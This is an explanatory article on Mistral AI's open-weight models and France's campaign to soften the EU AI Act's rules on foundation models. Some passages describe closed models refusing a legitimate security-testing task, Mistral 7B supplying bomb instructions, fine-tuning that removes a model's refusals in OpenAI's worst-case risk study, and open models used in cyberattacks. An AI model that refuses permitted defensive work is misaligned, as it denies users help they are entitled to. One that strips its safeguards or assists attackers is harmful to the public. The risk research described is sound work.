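# Mistral AI and France's defence of open-weight models in EU AI policy

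## Open-weight models, Mistral AI and the proposed EU law

Mistral AI is a Paris company that develops large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. It lets anyone download many of its models. Since 2023, Mistral and the French government have argued that the European Union should regulate AI models lightly, especially those that are free to download. They believe the law should govern how people use AI, such as to screen job applicants or diagnose patients, rather than the underlying models. They also argued that models anyone can download would keep Europe from depending on a few American companies. The main test of this argument came in 2023, when the EU negotiated the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence.

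### What a downloaded model allows

A language model is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training starts with random values and adjusts them, using an enormous quantity of text, until the model is good at predicting what comes next. A fairly short program then combines the weights with the user's text to produce a reply. Mistral's first model has 7.3 billion weights, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023). At two bytes each, they fill about 15 gigabytes, less than many video games.

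An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run, whatever else the developer keeps secret. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers that its owner or a partner controls. Customers send it text through a website or an API (a connection that lets one program call another) and get text back. Either kind can be a foundation model, which is a large model trained for many tasks, on which other people build applications. Either can also, in principle, be a frontier model, which is one of the most capable models at a given time.

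Anyone who downloads the model can run it on their own machines, so no document has to leave the building. How useful this is depends on the model's size. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 3* (2025) describes a 24-billion-parameter model that, in compressed form, fits on one gaming graphics card or a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. According to Cornelißen's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), the standard version of the company's trillion-parameter model of the same name, from October 2026, needs eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips. Most teams that want to run it will therefore need a data centre or a hosting company.

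Developers who have a model's weights can also change the model. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on the user's own examples, adapts a general model to legal drafting or a company's house style for far less than the original training cost. In *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), Mistral AI pointed out that developers with the weights could set their own guardrails and editorial tone. Fine-tuning can also remove guardrails. Unlike a closed provider, a developer that has published its weights cannot refuse requests from someone running a private copy or close that person's account.

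Inspection is the most limited of these freedoms. Researchers with the weights can record what happens inside the model as it works, and test it as often as they like without the owner watching. Mistral AI argued that this would let public institutions audit AI systems for flaws. But the weights do not show which texts were used in training, and some audits need that information.

Finally, people who download a model can keep using it after its developer retires it. Mistral retired one of its flagships from its own service on 30 March 2025, according to the documentation page *Mistral Large 2.0*. Months later, Mistral AI's *Model weights* page still offered the download, and existing copies still worked. Customers who reach a closed model through an API have no copy to keep using when the owner retires it. However, Mistral has acknowledged that Large 4 could make cyberattacks easier and plans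 to tighten its safeguards. As Cornelißen notes, people running their own copy will get the improvement only if they install the new version.

### Open weights and open source

Mistral and others often call open-weight models "open source", but that older term has a stricter meaning. Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose.

Mistral AI published Mistral 7B on 27 September 2023 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence that lets businesses build and sell products based on the model without paying Mistral. On 29 May 2024 the company released Codestral, a model for writing computer code, under its own Mistral AI Non-Production License, which covers research and non-commercial use (Mistral AI, 2024). A business that wants to build on Codestral must first reach an agreement with Mistral. Both models are open-weight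 because anyone can download them, but Codestral is not open source by any usual definition.

Mistral lists Mistral 7B under the Apache 2.0 licence, with no constraints on use. *Open Source and AI*, an analysis of the AI Act by the French consultancy inno3, instead names the instruction-following version of Mistral 7B as a supposedly open model with restrictive clauses, but Mistral's own list is better evidence.

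Whether even Mistral 7B counts as open-source AI depends on how much a developer must disclose about training data. A programmer can rebuild a browser from its source code, but nobody can rebuild a model from its weights alone, because the data and much of the method are missing. Baker (2026), in *Europe and Open Source AI*, reports that some people want developers to release all training data before they use the label, while others think this impractical because of copyright, privacy and data protection, and because very few models would qualify. The Open Source Initiative, the body that oversees open-source software licences, took a middle position. Its definition requires detailed information about the data but not always the data themselves. Baker, who co-founded the Mozilla project, expects the definition to keep changing for some time and suggests that the EU treat the Initiative's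 version as a minimum for public funding.

Mistral falls short of that minimum too, if its critics have the facts right. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models on how much their makers disclose, accuses the company of "open-washing", or taking credit for open source by publishing weights while withholding the data. Its entry for *Mistral Large 3*, a flagship from December 2025, lists the weights as available but no information on the data used for initial training or later fine-tuning. The Index prefers projects such as Apertus, a Swiss family of models with far more documentation. The complaint about the term "open source" is fair, but the weights and a permissive licence are enough to let people run, change and keep a model.

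### The company and its business

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral AI on 28 April 2023. They had worked at Meta and at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Mensch, the chief executive, testified under oath on 12 May 2026 to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he said they had become convinced at the big American companies that an oligopoly was forming, and had set up Mistral to counter it. The company was already presenting itself in September 2023 as an alternative to "the emerging AI oligopoly", which supports his account.

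Mensch told the deputies that Mistral gives models away to decentralise the market and displace established players. The company charges for related services. It hosts the models on its own machines and bills by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long. Mensch gave the example of 1 euro per million tokens a customer sends in and 3 euros per million the model generates. Clients that want the software on their own hardware pay a licence fee for Mistral's platform, plus the cost of engineers who build applications with them. Mensch reported about 1,000 employees and a revenue target of 1 billion euros for the end of 2026, with roughly three quarters of sales in Europe. The clients he listed were large companies and public bodies, including BNP Paribas, Stellantis and the French employment agency.

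This business is vulnerable because a rival can host the free weights and sell the tokens without having paid for the training. Mistral made a similar complaint when it introduced the Codestral licence, saying that partners were building high-margin products on its models and that their success "sometimes fails to contribute" to Mistral's own. Mistral also benefits from the same arrangement. By November 2026 its *Models Overview* listed open-weight models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek beside its own.

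### Releases and licences, 2023 to 2026

Mistral never promised to make all its models open. Its post launching Mistral 7B announced open models "in parallel to" a commercial offering, and its first closed model, Mistral Medium, arrived in December 2023, within eight months of the company's founding. Mistral Large followed on 26 February 2024. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted that both were available only through the company's API, but the launch post, *Au Large* (2024), says Microsoft's Azure cloud also sold access. Mistral did not release Mistral Large's weights to the general public, though the post says customers with sensitive uses could arrange to receive them and run the model themselves.

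For the rest of 2024 Mistral mostly published the weights of its larger models but restricted their use, as with Codestral in May. Mistral Large 2, released in July, carried the Mistral Research License, which, according to Willison (2025), prohibited commercial deployment unless the user negotiated a separate licence. Businesses therefore had to pay to use Mistral's best model, but smaller models such as Mistral Nemo still came out under Apache 2.0, which allowed free commercial use.

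When Mistral AI released Mistral Small 3 on 30 January 2025, it renewed its commitment to Apache 2.0 for general-purpose models and said it would move away from the research licence, while keeping some specialised models commercial. Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, does not appear among the downloads on the company's weights page. The change reached the top of the range in December 2025 with Mistral Large 3, which the company lists under Apache 2.0 and which was the first Large model that any business could use freely.

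Mistral AI introduced new exceptions the same month, when it released Devstral 2, a coding model, under its *Modified MIT License* (2025). The ordinary MIT licence is among the most permissive in software, but Mistral's version gives no rights to companies with more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue. *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026), released on 28 April 2026, also has a modified MIT licence, and The Decoder reported that it makes exceptions for high-revenue companies.

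Large 4 brought a different restriction. Mistral opened a preview through its API on 6 October 2026 and promised in *Introducing Mistral Large 4* to publish the weights by the end of the month. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it did so on 29 October. The licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, commercially or not, with one exception. Cornelißen explains that a company of any size that sells access to hosted models needs Mistral's permission for any commercial use, while a firm that builds Large 4 into a fixed feature of its own software does not. The licence is vague about products in which customers can type more or less what they like.

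That exception protects Mistral's revenue by preventing rival hosts from selling Large 4 without a deal. It also takes the model outside the usual definition of open source, which does not let a licence exclude a type of business. Mistral has therefore returned more firmly to open weights for its flagships since 2025 than to open-source licences, though Mistral Small 4 is still under Apache 2.0.

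### The AI Act in mid-2023

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before Mistral existed. The draft sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. It placed heavy duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing, requiring documentation, human oversight and checks before sale. Chatbots had to make clear to users that they were dealing with a machine, and most other software, such as spam filters, faced no new obligations. As inno3 points out, the proposal contained no provision on general-purpose models. It covered only systems, the applications that people build on top of them.

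This design was reasonable for software with a single purpose but fitted general-purpose models badly. If a small firm built a recruitment tool on another company's language model, the 2021 draft would have made the small firm answer for the tool's accuracy and bias, even though it had no say in how the other company trained the model and perhaps no way to find out. The problem became hard to ignore after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A week later, the Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states sit, agreed a position that would have extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems and left the Commission to settle the details afterwards.

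The European Parliament went further in the version of the law it adopted on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. A new Article 28b put duties directly on the makers of foundation models. They would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy; control the quality of their training data; test their models throughout development; write technical documentation for the companies building on them; and register them in an EU database. Makers of models that generate text or images would also have to guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

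Parliament's text exempted most free and open-source AI components from the law but expressly excluded foundation models from that exemption, so a company that gave away such a model's weights would have the same duties as one that sold access. Mistral was seven weeks old at the time and had not released a model.

None of this was law yet, because Parliament and the Council must both approve the same text. When their versions differ, they usually settle the differences in a trilogue, a series of closed meetings with the Commission. For the AI Act, Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led Parliament's team. The holder of the Council's rotating presidency, Sweden until the end of June 2023 and then Spain, spoke for the 27 governments. The Commission, with Thierry Breton as internal market commissioner, defended its proposal and looked for compromises.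 Companies had no seat in the meetings, so those that wanted to change the text had to work through the negotiators.

The negotiators work from a table that shows the three institutions' versions side by side, with a last column for the agreed wording. Officials settle the easy articles between meetings and leave the contested ones to the politicians. The presidency can make concessions only within its mandate from the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, and has to return to them to go further. Any deal is provisional until Parliament and the Council have each voted on it. In the Council, approval requires 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Four states with more than 35 percent of the population between them can block it, so a large country with a few allies can put the whole law at risk.

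## France's campaign in the 2023 AI Act negotiations and its result

In autumn 2023, the Spanish presidency of the Council sought a compromise between Parliament, which wanted binding rules for every foundation model, and governments that wanted none. It proposed tiers, with stricter requirements for the models likely to have the most impact. The French government wanted looser rules. Its digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called Parliament's position "excessive" and said it could stop European companies from building their own rival to ChatGPT, according to AI Business' *France*.

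The talks broke down on 9 and 10 November. France, Germany and Italy rejected the tiers, while Parliament would not accept a law that left out foundation models. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that on 15 November Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, suggested leaving the rules for these models to a future AI authority and later implementing acts, though he said this was not the outcome he wanted. On 17 November President Emmanuel Macron called for regulating uses of AI rather than the technologies, as Firstpost's *France Prez Emmanuel Macron warns against over regulating artificial intelligence* (2023) reported. The next day, the three governments set out the same idea in writing.

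### The non-paper of 18 November

Italy, France and Germany set out their position in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, a non-paper of about two pages. Non-papers are unofficial position documents that governments circulate during negotiations. The three governments begin by thanking the Spanish presidency and supporting the Commission's original proposal, then state their principle that the Act covers "the application of AI and not the technology as such".

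They therefore distinguished models from general-purpose AI systems, and were willing to let the law regulate the systems. For foundation models they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", based on principles that the G7 countries were drawing up in the Hiroshima process.

The only mandatory element was the model card, a document in which a developer would have to explain how its model works, what it can do and where its limits lie. The governments' examples of what a card might cover came from existing industry practice and included the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The governments set no standard that a model would have to meet, so a developer could comply by disclosing poor test results.

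An AI governance body "could" write guidelines and check the cards, and it should make suspected violations public. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code. There would be no sanctions at first. They could follow only after an observation period, whose length the governments left open, and only if developers had repeatedly breached the transparency requirements without correcting the problem. Officials would also have to analyse the failures and carry out an impact assessment first. A developer that published no card would probably have risked little more than embarrassment for some years.

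The governments also said they were "opposed to a two-tier approach for foundation models", without giving a reason. Mensch attacked the proposal on social media, according to Fortune (2024). Mistral opposed the tiers even though they would have put the heaviest duties on OpenAI and Google and spared a small newcomer. The most likely explanation is that Mistral expected to build models large enough for the upper tier.

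The non-paper never mentions open source or open weights, and it uses the word "openness" only once, in reference to digital markets. French officials did not ask for special treatment of open models in this document, whatever they said about them elsewhere. A closed developer such as OpenAI would have gained as much from the proposal as Mistral, and developers would have had to write the same model card whether or not they published their weights.

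### From deadlock to the February vote

Agence Europe called the non-paper a U-turn and judged that a compromise based on tiers was becoming less likely. The negotiators were still deadlocked after a technical meeting on 27 November. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that Parliament would accept a code of conduct only if it came with some basic obligations, such as giving technical information to companies that build on a model. For models that posed systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, Parliament wanted binding rules on testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact. The Spanish presidency, now bound by the objections of three large states, said it would not go beyond codes.

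Outside groups lobbied on both sides. Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, told the three governments to stop delaying the law. Six technology industry groups, including BSA and CCIA, complained of unclear definitions and asked for a form of co-regulation. In Marseille in late November, Breton, the French commissioner defending the Act, criticised the resistance; the technology company HyScaler predicted on its blog that his strong words would win him little support in Paris. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) described "intense discussions" on the subject among the member states' ambassadors on 1 December.

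The last trilogue began on 6 December and ended on the night of the 8th with a deal that set binding rules for foundation models and stricter ones for the most capable. Breton called the deal "Historic!", according to Futuribles' *The European Union agrees on AI Act*. Two days after the deal, Mistral released the weights of Mixtral 8x7B, a model that rivalled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on many tests. Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) used the release to argue that the negotiators had left gaps, including the lack of basic safety standards for all foundation models and the unsolved problem of open-source ones.

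In Toulouse on 11 December, Macron attacked the deal. "I think it's not a good idea and I say it in all honesty," he said, as translated in Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* (2023). He complained that Europe would regulate "things that we no longer produce or invent". Računalniške novice's *Emmanuel Macron warns that the new act on artificial intelligence may hinder* (2023) gives a fuller version, in which Macron names Mistral as an example of French genius. He said that France led continental Europe in AI and was close behind Britain, which would have no such rules for foundation models, but that all of them were far behind the Americans and the Chinese. He added that Europe would have to look at the rules again if it lost leaders or pioneers because of the law.

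Macron's criticism could still affect the law because the Council had not yet voted. Računalniške novice reported early discussions between France, Germany and Italy about changing or blocking the text, though its unnamed sources expected the law to pass. The three countries have nearly half of the EU's population, so they needed only one more state for a blocking minority. In January the Commission's competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, replied to Macron in the *Financial Times* that the law would strengthen innovation and give companies legal certainty, according to ANSA (2024). Germany announced its support for the law at the end of that month, which left France without enough votes to block it. On 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 states, including France, approved the text. Parliament approved it on 13 March.

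### Who persuaded whom

In 2022 Cédric O, then Macron's secretary of state for digital affairs, told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if that meant different rules in Europe and America. When Mistral launched in 2023, he was one of its advisers and major shareholders, as were two founders of the French health insurer Alan, according to Fortune (2025). He also became its main lobbyist, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that tracks corporate influence in Brussels. O helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies argued that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

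The Observatory reports that the French transparency authority had barred O from lobbying his former colleagues in government and from owning shares in tech companies. It also cites a press estimate that his Mistral shares had earned him 23 million euros. French senators have criticised his conflict of interest, but the Observatory cites no ruling that he broke the authority's conditions and describes no meeting at which he lobbied a former colleague. O and Mensch both sat on the government's advisory committee on generative AI, where Google and Meta also had seats. This gave O a legitimate route to ministers, which makes it hard to tell advising from lobbying.

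Mistral had remarkable access to senior officials for such a small company. The Observatory says that it had 22 employees, and that its representatives met Roberto Viola, head of the Commission's digital department, just over two months after the company's founding. Macron invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time he had said something one week and seen the head of state announce something based on it the next. This is strong evidence of access but weaker evidence about the AI Act, because the Observatory does not say which announcement Polu meant, and he was not speaking for Mistral.

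The German start-up Aleph Alpha lobbied in parallel. Between June and November 2023 it had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended the cabinet's August retreat. The German watchdog LobbyControl obtained lobbying papers in which the company insisted that the law should regulate applications, not models. The German government later took that position. In October the economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly" rules after meeting French and Italian officials and industry representatives.

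The Observatory, drawing on LobbyControl and the French Observatoire des Multinationales, concludes from this that the two start-ups and Big Tech captured the process. DataEthics likewise says that Mistral led Macron to oppose parts of the draft. The meetings, O's shareholding and the match between the companies' requests and the governments' position are well supported, but the claim that the companies caused that position is an inference. Macron had long courted technology firms and wanted a French champion, so he might have taken the same line without these meetings.

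Mistral argued its case publicly on the merits. In a post that Willison (2023) preserved, Mensch compared models to a programming language and said that nothing about them justified changing the existing rules. O's letter argued on grounds of competitiveness. Neither argument addresses the complaint about privileged access. Once the law was settled, Mensch told *Le Monde* that it was "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis praised the last-minute improvements. The Observatory presents these remarks as a sign of victory. They also undercut Macron's warning in Toulouse, since the company he had said was likely to suffer was content with the result.

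Suspicion grew on 26 February 2024, less than four weeks after the ambassadors' vote, when Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral AI. Mistral had asked for leniency so that Europe could resist American dominance. Under the partnership, Microsoft would offer Mistral's models to its customers and supply Mistral with computing resources. Microsoft also invested 15 million euros. On the same day, Mistral launched Mistral Large without releasing the weights. It did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

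The tech journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the deal had been in preparation during the negotiations. He reported that people involved in the talks had noticed lobbying by Microsoft and Google fade towards the end because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. Although the partnership and its date are established, a hidden arrangement is only suspected. Microsoft could just as well have lobbied less, without any agreement, because a sympathetic European start-up was making the argument better than it could. Its investment was also small, at less than 1 percent of Mistral's December valuation of 2 billion euros.

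### What France got

The final law calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models" and covers them in a separate chapter. The table compares its main terms with the two earlier positions.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Non-paper, November 2023 | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for every model | Reduce risks, control data quality, test, document, register | Publish a model card | Document, respect copyright, summarise training content |
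| Stricter upper tier | No | No | Yes: test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| Fines | Yes | Not at first | Yes |
| Open models | Same duties as closed ones | No mention | Exempt from most documentation in the lower tier |

France lost by the non-paper's own terms, because the law imposes binding duties on models, has two tiers and provides for fines. GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez-faire* says that France tried "unsuccessfully" to water down the Act. The Observatory compares the law with Parliament's June text and counts the result as a victory for industry, because most of the binding obligations disappeared for models below the upper tier. Each is right by its own baseline, but the Observatory gives the November campaign too much credit. The Spanish presidency had proposed lighter treatment for ordinary models before the three governments objected, and the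 final law resembles the Spanish proposal much more than theirs. France may have made the lower tier lighter still, but it could not remove the upper one.

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties for the lower tier. A provider, the company that puts a model on the market, must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give other information to firms that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting owners' opt-outs from having their work mined for training, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it trained on.

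Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two obligations. They must still have a copyright policy, publish a summary of their training data, and cooperate with the authorities. The summary matters for a company like Mistral, whose critics complain about secrecy over training data, because publishing the weights does not excuse it from describing the data. The exemption also disadvantages customers. A small firm that builds a recruitment tool on an exempt model, for example, has no right under Article 53 to the documentation that a closed provider would have to provide. Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* makes a similar objection, that the Act passes responsibility for testing to the people who redevelop open models.

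The non-paper did not ask for this exemption, so it is hard to credit the document with it. Parliament's June text had excluded all foundation models from its open-source exemption, while the exemption in the final law excludes only those with systemic risk.

### Where the upper tier begins

Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or FLOP. One such operation is a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb gives the total:

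training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations each parameter requires per token of text, with two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights.

A hypothetical model with 40 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold. A model with 120 billion parameters, trained on the same number of tokens, needs 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. The smaller model would also cross the threshold if its developer trained it on about 42 trillion tokens. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and the formula counts only the weights in use, so a trillion-parameter model can need far less compute than its size suggests.

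A provider that crosses the threshold, or knows that it will, has two weeks to notify the Commission. It can argue that its model is less capable than the threshold implies, and the Commission decides. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the upper tier if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. In March 2024 the Observatory complained that GPT-4 was the only system above the line. That was a fair description, but a fixed threshold covers more models as developers spend more on training.

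Under the extra duties in Article 55, providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its servers against theft and attack. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 104* reproduces the Act's explanation that being transparent and open-source is not a sufficient reason to escape these obligations. A duty to protect weights from theft fits awkwardly with a plan to publish them, but testing and risk assessment are still useful because a provider can do both before release and cannot recall the weights afterwards.

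### What counts as open source

The exemption depends on the term "open source", which Mistral has used loosely. Under Article 53, a model must have a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and its weights and information on its architecture and use must be public. The Commission published its interpretation in July 2025 in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. In its FAQ on the guidelines, it says the licence must be "truly" free and open-source and grant these rights "without monetisation". The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

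Mistral 7B and Mistral Large 3, both under Apache 2.0, meet the licence condition, but Codestral, which has a non-commercial licence, does not. Devstral 2's revenue limit and Large 4's restriction on hosting companies probably disqualify those models too. In that case, Mistral must provide the full documentation for them even if they are below the compute threshold.

Under the Commission's lenient rules for adapting models, someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if the new training uses more than a third of the original compute, a threshold that almost no ordinary user of a Mistral model will approach. Anyone who exceeds it has to document only the changes.

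### The Code of Practice and enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. A few weeks earlier the Commission had published a Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply. Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The three governments had wanted codes in place of legal duties, but under the Act a provider that does not sign must still meet the duties and satisfy the Commission by other means.

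The Commission's AI Office promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. If Mistral reaches its target of 1 billion euros in revenue, its maximum fine would be about 30 million euros. Four months later, it is too early to tell how readily the Commission will use this power. Models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Mistral 7B and Mistral Small 3, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Large 3 and Large 4 came later and have no grace period.

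## The argument for regulating uses of AI instead of models

Mensch was making much the same case in public six weeks before Macron and the three governments asked for a law on uses of AI. At a conference in October 2023, he described Mistral's models as a tool for developers, "almost as a programming language", according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). In November he compared them to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, he argued, but no government regulates the language; governments ban the malware, and organisations strengthen their networks against it. In the post that Willison preserved, Mensch called a foundation model "an engine devoid of usage" and said lawmakers should treat it as they treat C.

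The argument starts from the premise that a model has no purpose until somebody builds it into an application. People come to harm through applications, such as a tool that unfairly rejects job candidates. The company that makes the application knows what it is for, so it can test for that harm, and the law can require it to. To pass the tests, the company will look for a reliable model, and this demand will push model makers to improve without any law addressed to them. Mensch has separately claimed that releasing models openly carries no risk and brings benefits, because outsiders can inspect and repair them.

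### A hiring tool and a criminal

Suppose a small firm uses one of Mistral's open models to build a tool that ranks job applications. Before selling it, the firm can submit the same CVs under men's and women's names and compare the rankings. Testing the model alone would reveal much less, because the rankings depend on the firm's instructions and any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), so someone has to test the finished product whatever precautions the model maker has taken. The employer that uses the tool, called the deployer in the AI Act, is also easy to identify. If the tool discriminates, a regulator can act against both the firm and the employer, and rejected candidates know whom to complain about.

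Mensch's argument works well here, although the firm may not be able to find the cause of a bias it detects without information on the training data. Tse and colleagues add that a flaw in a popular open model spreads to every application built on it. If a thousand firms use the same model, it makes little sense to have them all look for the same flaw while the model's developer has no duty to look for it.

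Commercial pressure improves models in ways that customers care about. A bank will pay for a chatbot that does not embarrass it, but it has little reason to pay for a model that a stranger cannot misuse, and customers who do security work want fewer refusals. When Mistral released its first model in September 2023, users found that it would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which ChatGPT and Meta's Llama refused to give. "It was not a mistake," Mensch told the conference. He thought the safest method was to build a model that answers everything and then instruct it on what to refuse. He held application makers responsible for safe distribution, though he accepted that companies like his should give them the tools.

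Product rules do not cover a person who downloads a model to commit fraud or break into a network, since that person sells no product, and such a person will not test anything. Criminal law does apply, but only after the crime and only if the police can find the culprit. The comparison with C is also weakest here, because a C compiler translates a program that someone has already worked out how to write, whereas a model can supply some of the missing knowledge. The bomb instructions came from the model with no application in between. However, much of the information a model can provide is also available in libraries and through search engines, so what matters is how much help the model adds.

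### Objections to open release

A closed provider can turn some criminals away. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer cannot take back weights it has published, see who is using them or trace an incident to a user. Anyone who removes the safeguards can pass the altered copy to everyone else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the spread of risk as irreversible and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, publishes open models itself, so these objections are hard to dismiss as lobbying by closed companies.

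Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should apply stricter limits before an open release than before a closed one, because they will have few ways to respond afterwards. They do not conclude that open release is a mistake, and they list benefits including independent audits, safety research that needs access to the weights, and private use on local machines. They also cite *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of a large expert review, for the judgement that such benefits may outweigh the added risk. They found no substantial evidence that open release increases the risk of loss of control, meaning AI systems escaping human direction.

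They also point out that the largest open models require expensive hardware and expertise to run and modify, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers. This limits the risk less than it seems to, because attackers can rent hardware and can often use a smaller model.

### How much risk does an open model add?

OpenAI tried to measure this in August 2025, before releasing its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them. It kept its general abilities. They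 then trained one version on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

They compared the results with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that did not refuse requests. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house biology tests and did worse on the other three. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, ran further biology tests, on which gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than an open model from DeepSeek. It also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level, which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisory group concluded that the modified gpt-oss was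 also below that level.

This is good evidence for the reply that open models often add little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond that of tools people already have. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same hostile training, so the true gap between them and gpt-oss was probably smaller than the measured gap. But OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release, and the result is more than a year old and does not carry over to stronger models. Using marginal risk as the only standard is also a problem, because each developer can say its model adds little to the risk from the previous release, even though the total after ten releases may be large.

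The study also counts against the first step of Mensch's argument. OpenAI could test for dangerous abilities before anyone had built an application, and it could decide to withhold the weights only before release.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining software meant for testing an organisation's own defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October. The agency said the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

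That is enough to reject the claim that open release carries no risk. It does not show how much of the rise open models caused, because attackers were also buying illicit access through resellers and Martin does not separate the two. The agency also said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Mensch's 2023 advice to strengthen networks therefore still makes sense, but it may not be enough for now. David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

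### Defenders and small firms

Supporters of open models reply that defenders need them too. A security team often has to reproduce a flaw to prove that it is real before repairing it, and closed models may refuse to help. Mistral AI's announcement of Large 4 cites a test of this task on which Large 4 scored 82 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused. A team running its own copy also does not have to worry about losing access during an attack. These are real advantages, but only the second depends on having the weights, because the developer of a closed model could give vetted security teams a version with fewer restrictions.

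Another reply is that rules on models burden small firms. Mensch told the French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that Mistral had a compliance team of five, according to the Assemblée nationale. He called this manageable for Mistral but frightening for someone starting a company, and said technology regulation favours large firms because they can absorb the cost. Five of about 1,000 staff is not a heavy load, and the team handles data protection and copyright law as well as the AI Act. Mensch said the main burden was Europe's lack of a unified market, with different labour and tax rules in each country.

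The point about small firms can also count against him, because regulating only uses moves the work of compliance to application makers, many of which are much smaller than Mistral. A small company that makes a hiring tool would be better off if the model's maker had already tested the model and had to share the results. A rule limited to the most expensive models would also spare most start-ups that train their own.

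### Mensch's claim about Mythos

At the same hearing, a deputy asked Mensch whether he had been able to try Mythos, an Anthropic model, and whether it was as powerful as people said. Anthropic had restricted access to it the previous month because of its hacking ability. Mensch did not say whether he had used it, but replied that one of his American competitors was very good at "the marketing of fear". He said that models at every company had been getting steadily and predictably better at finding flaws for six months, all at the same time. He added that another American company and some Chinese developers had models that did exactly what Mythos did, and that Mistral's own models could find all the vulnerabilities Mythos was said to have uncovered.

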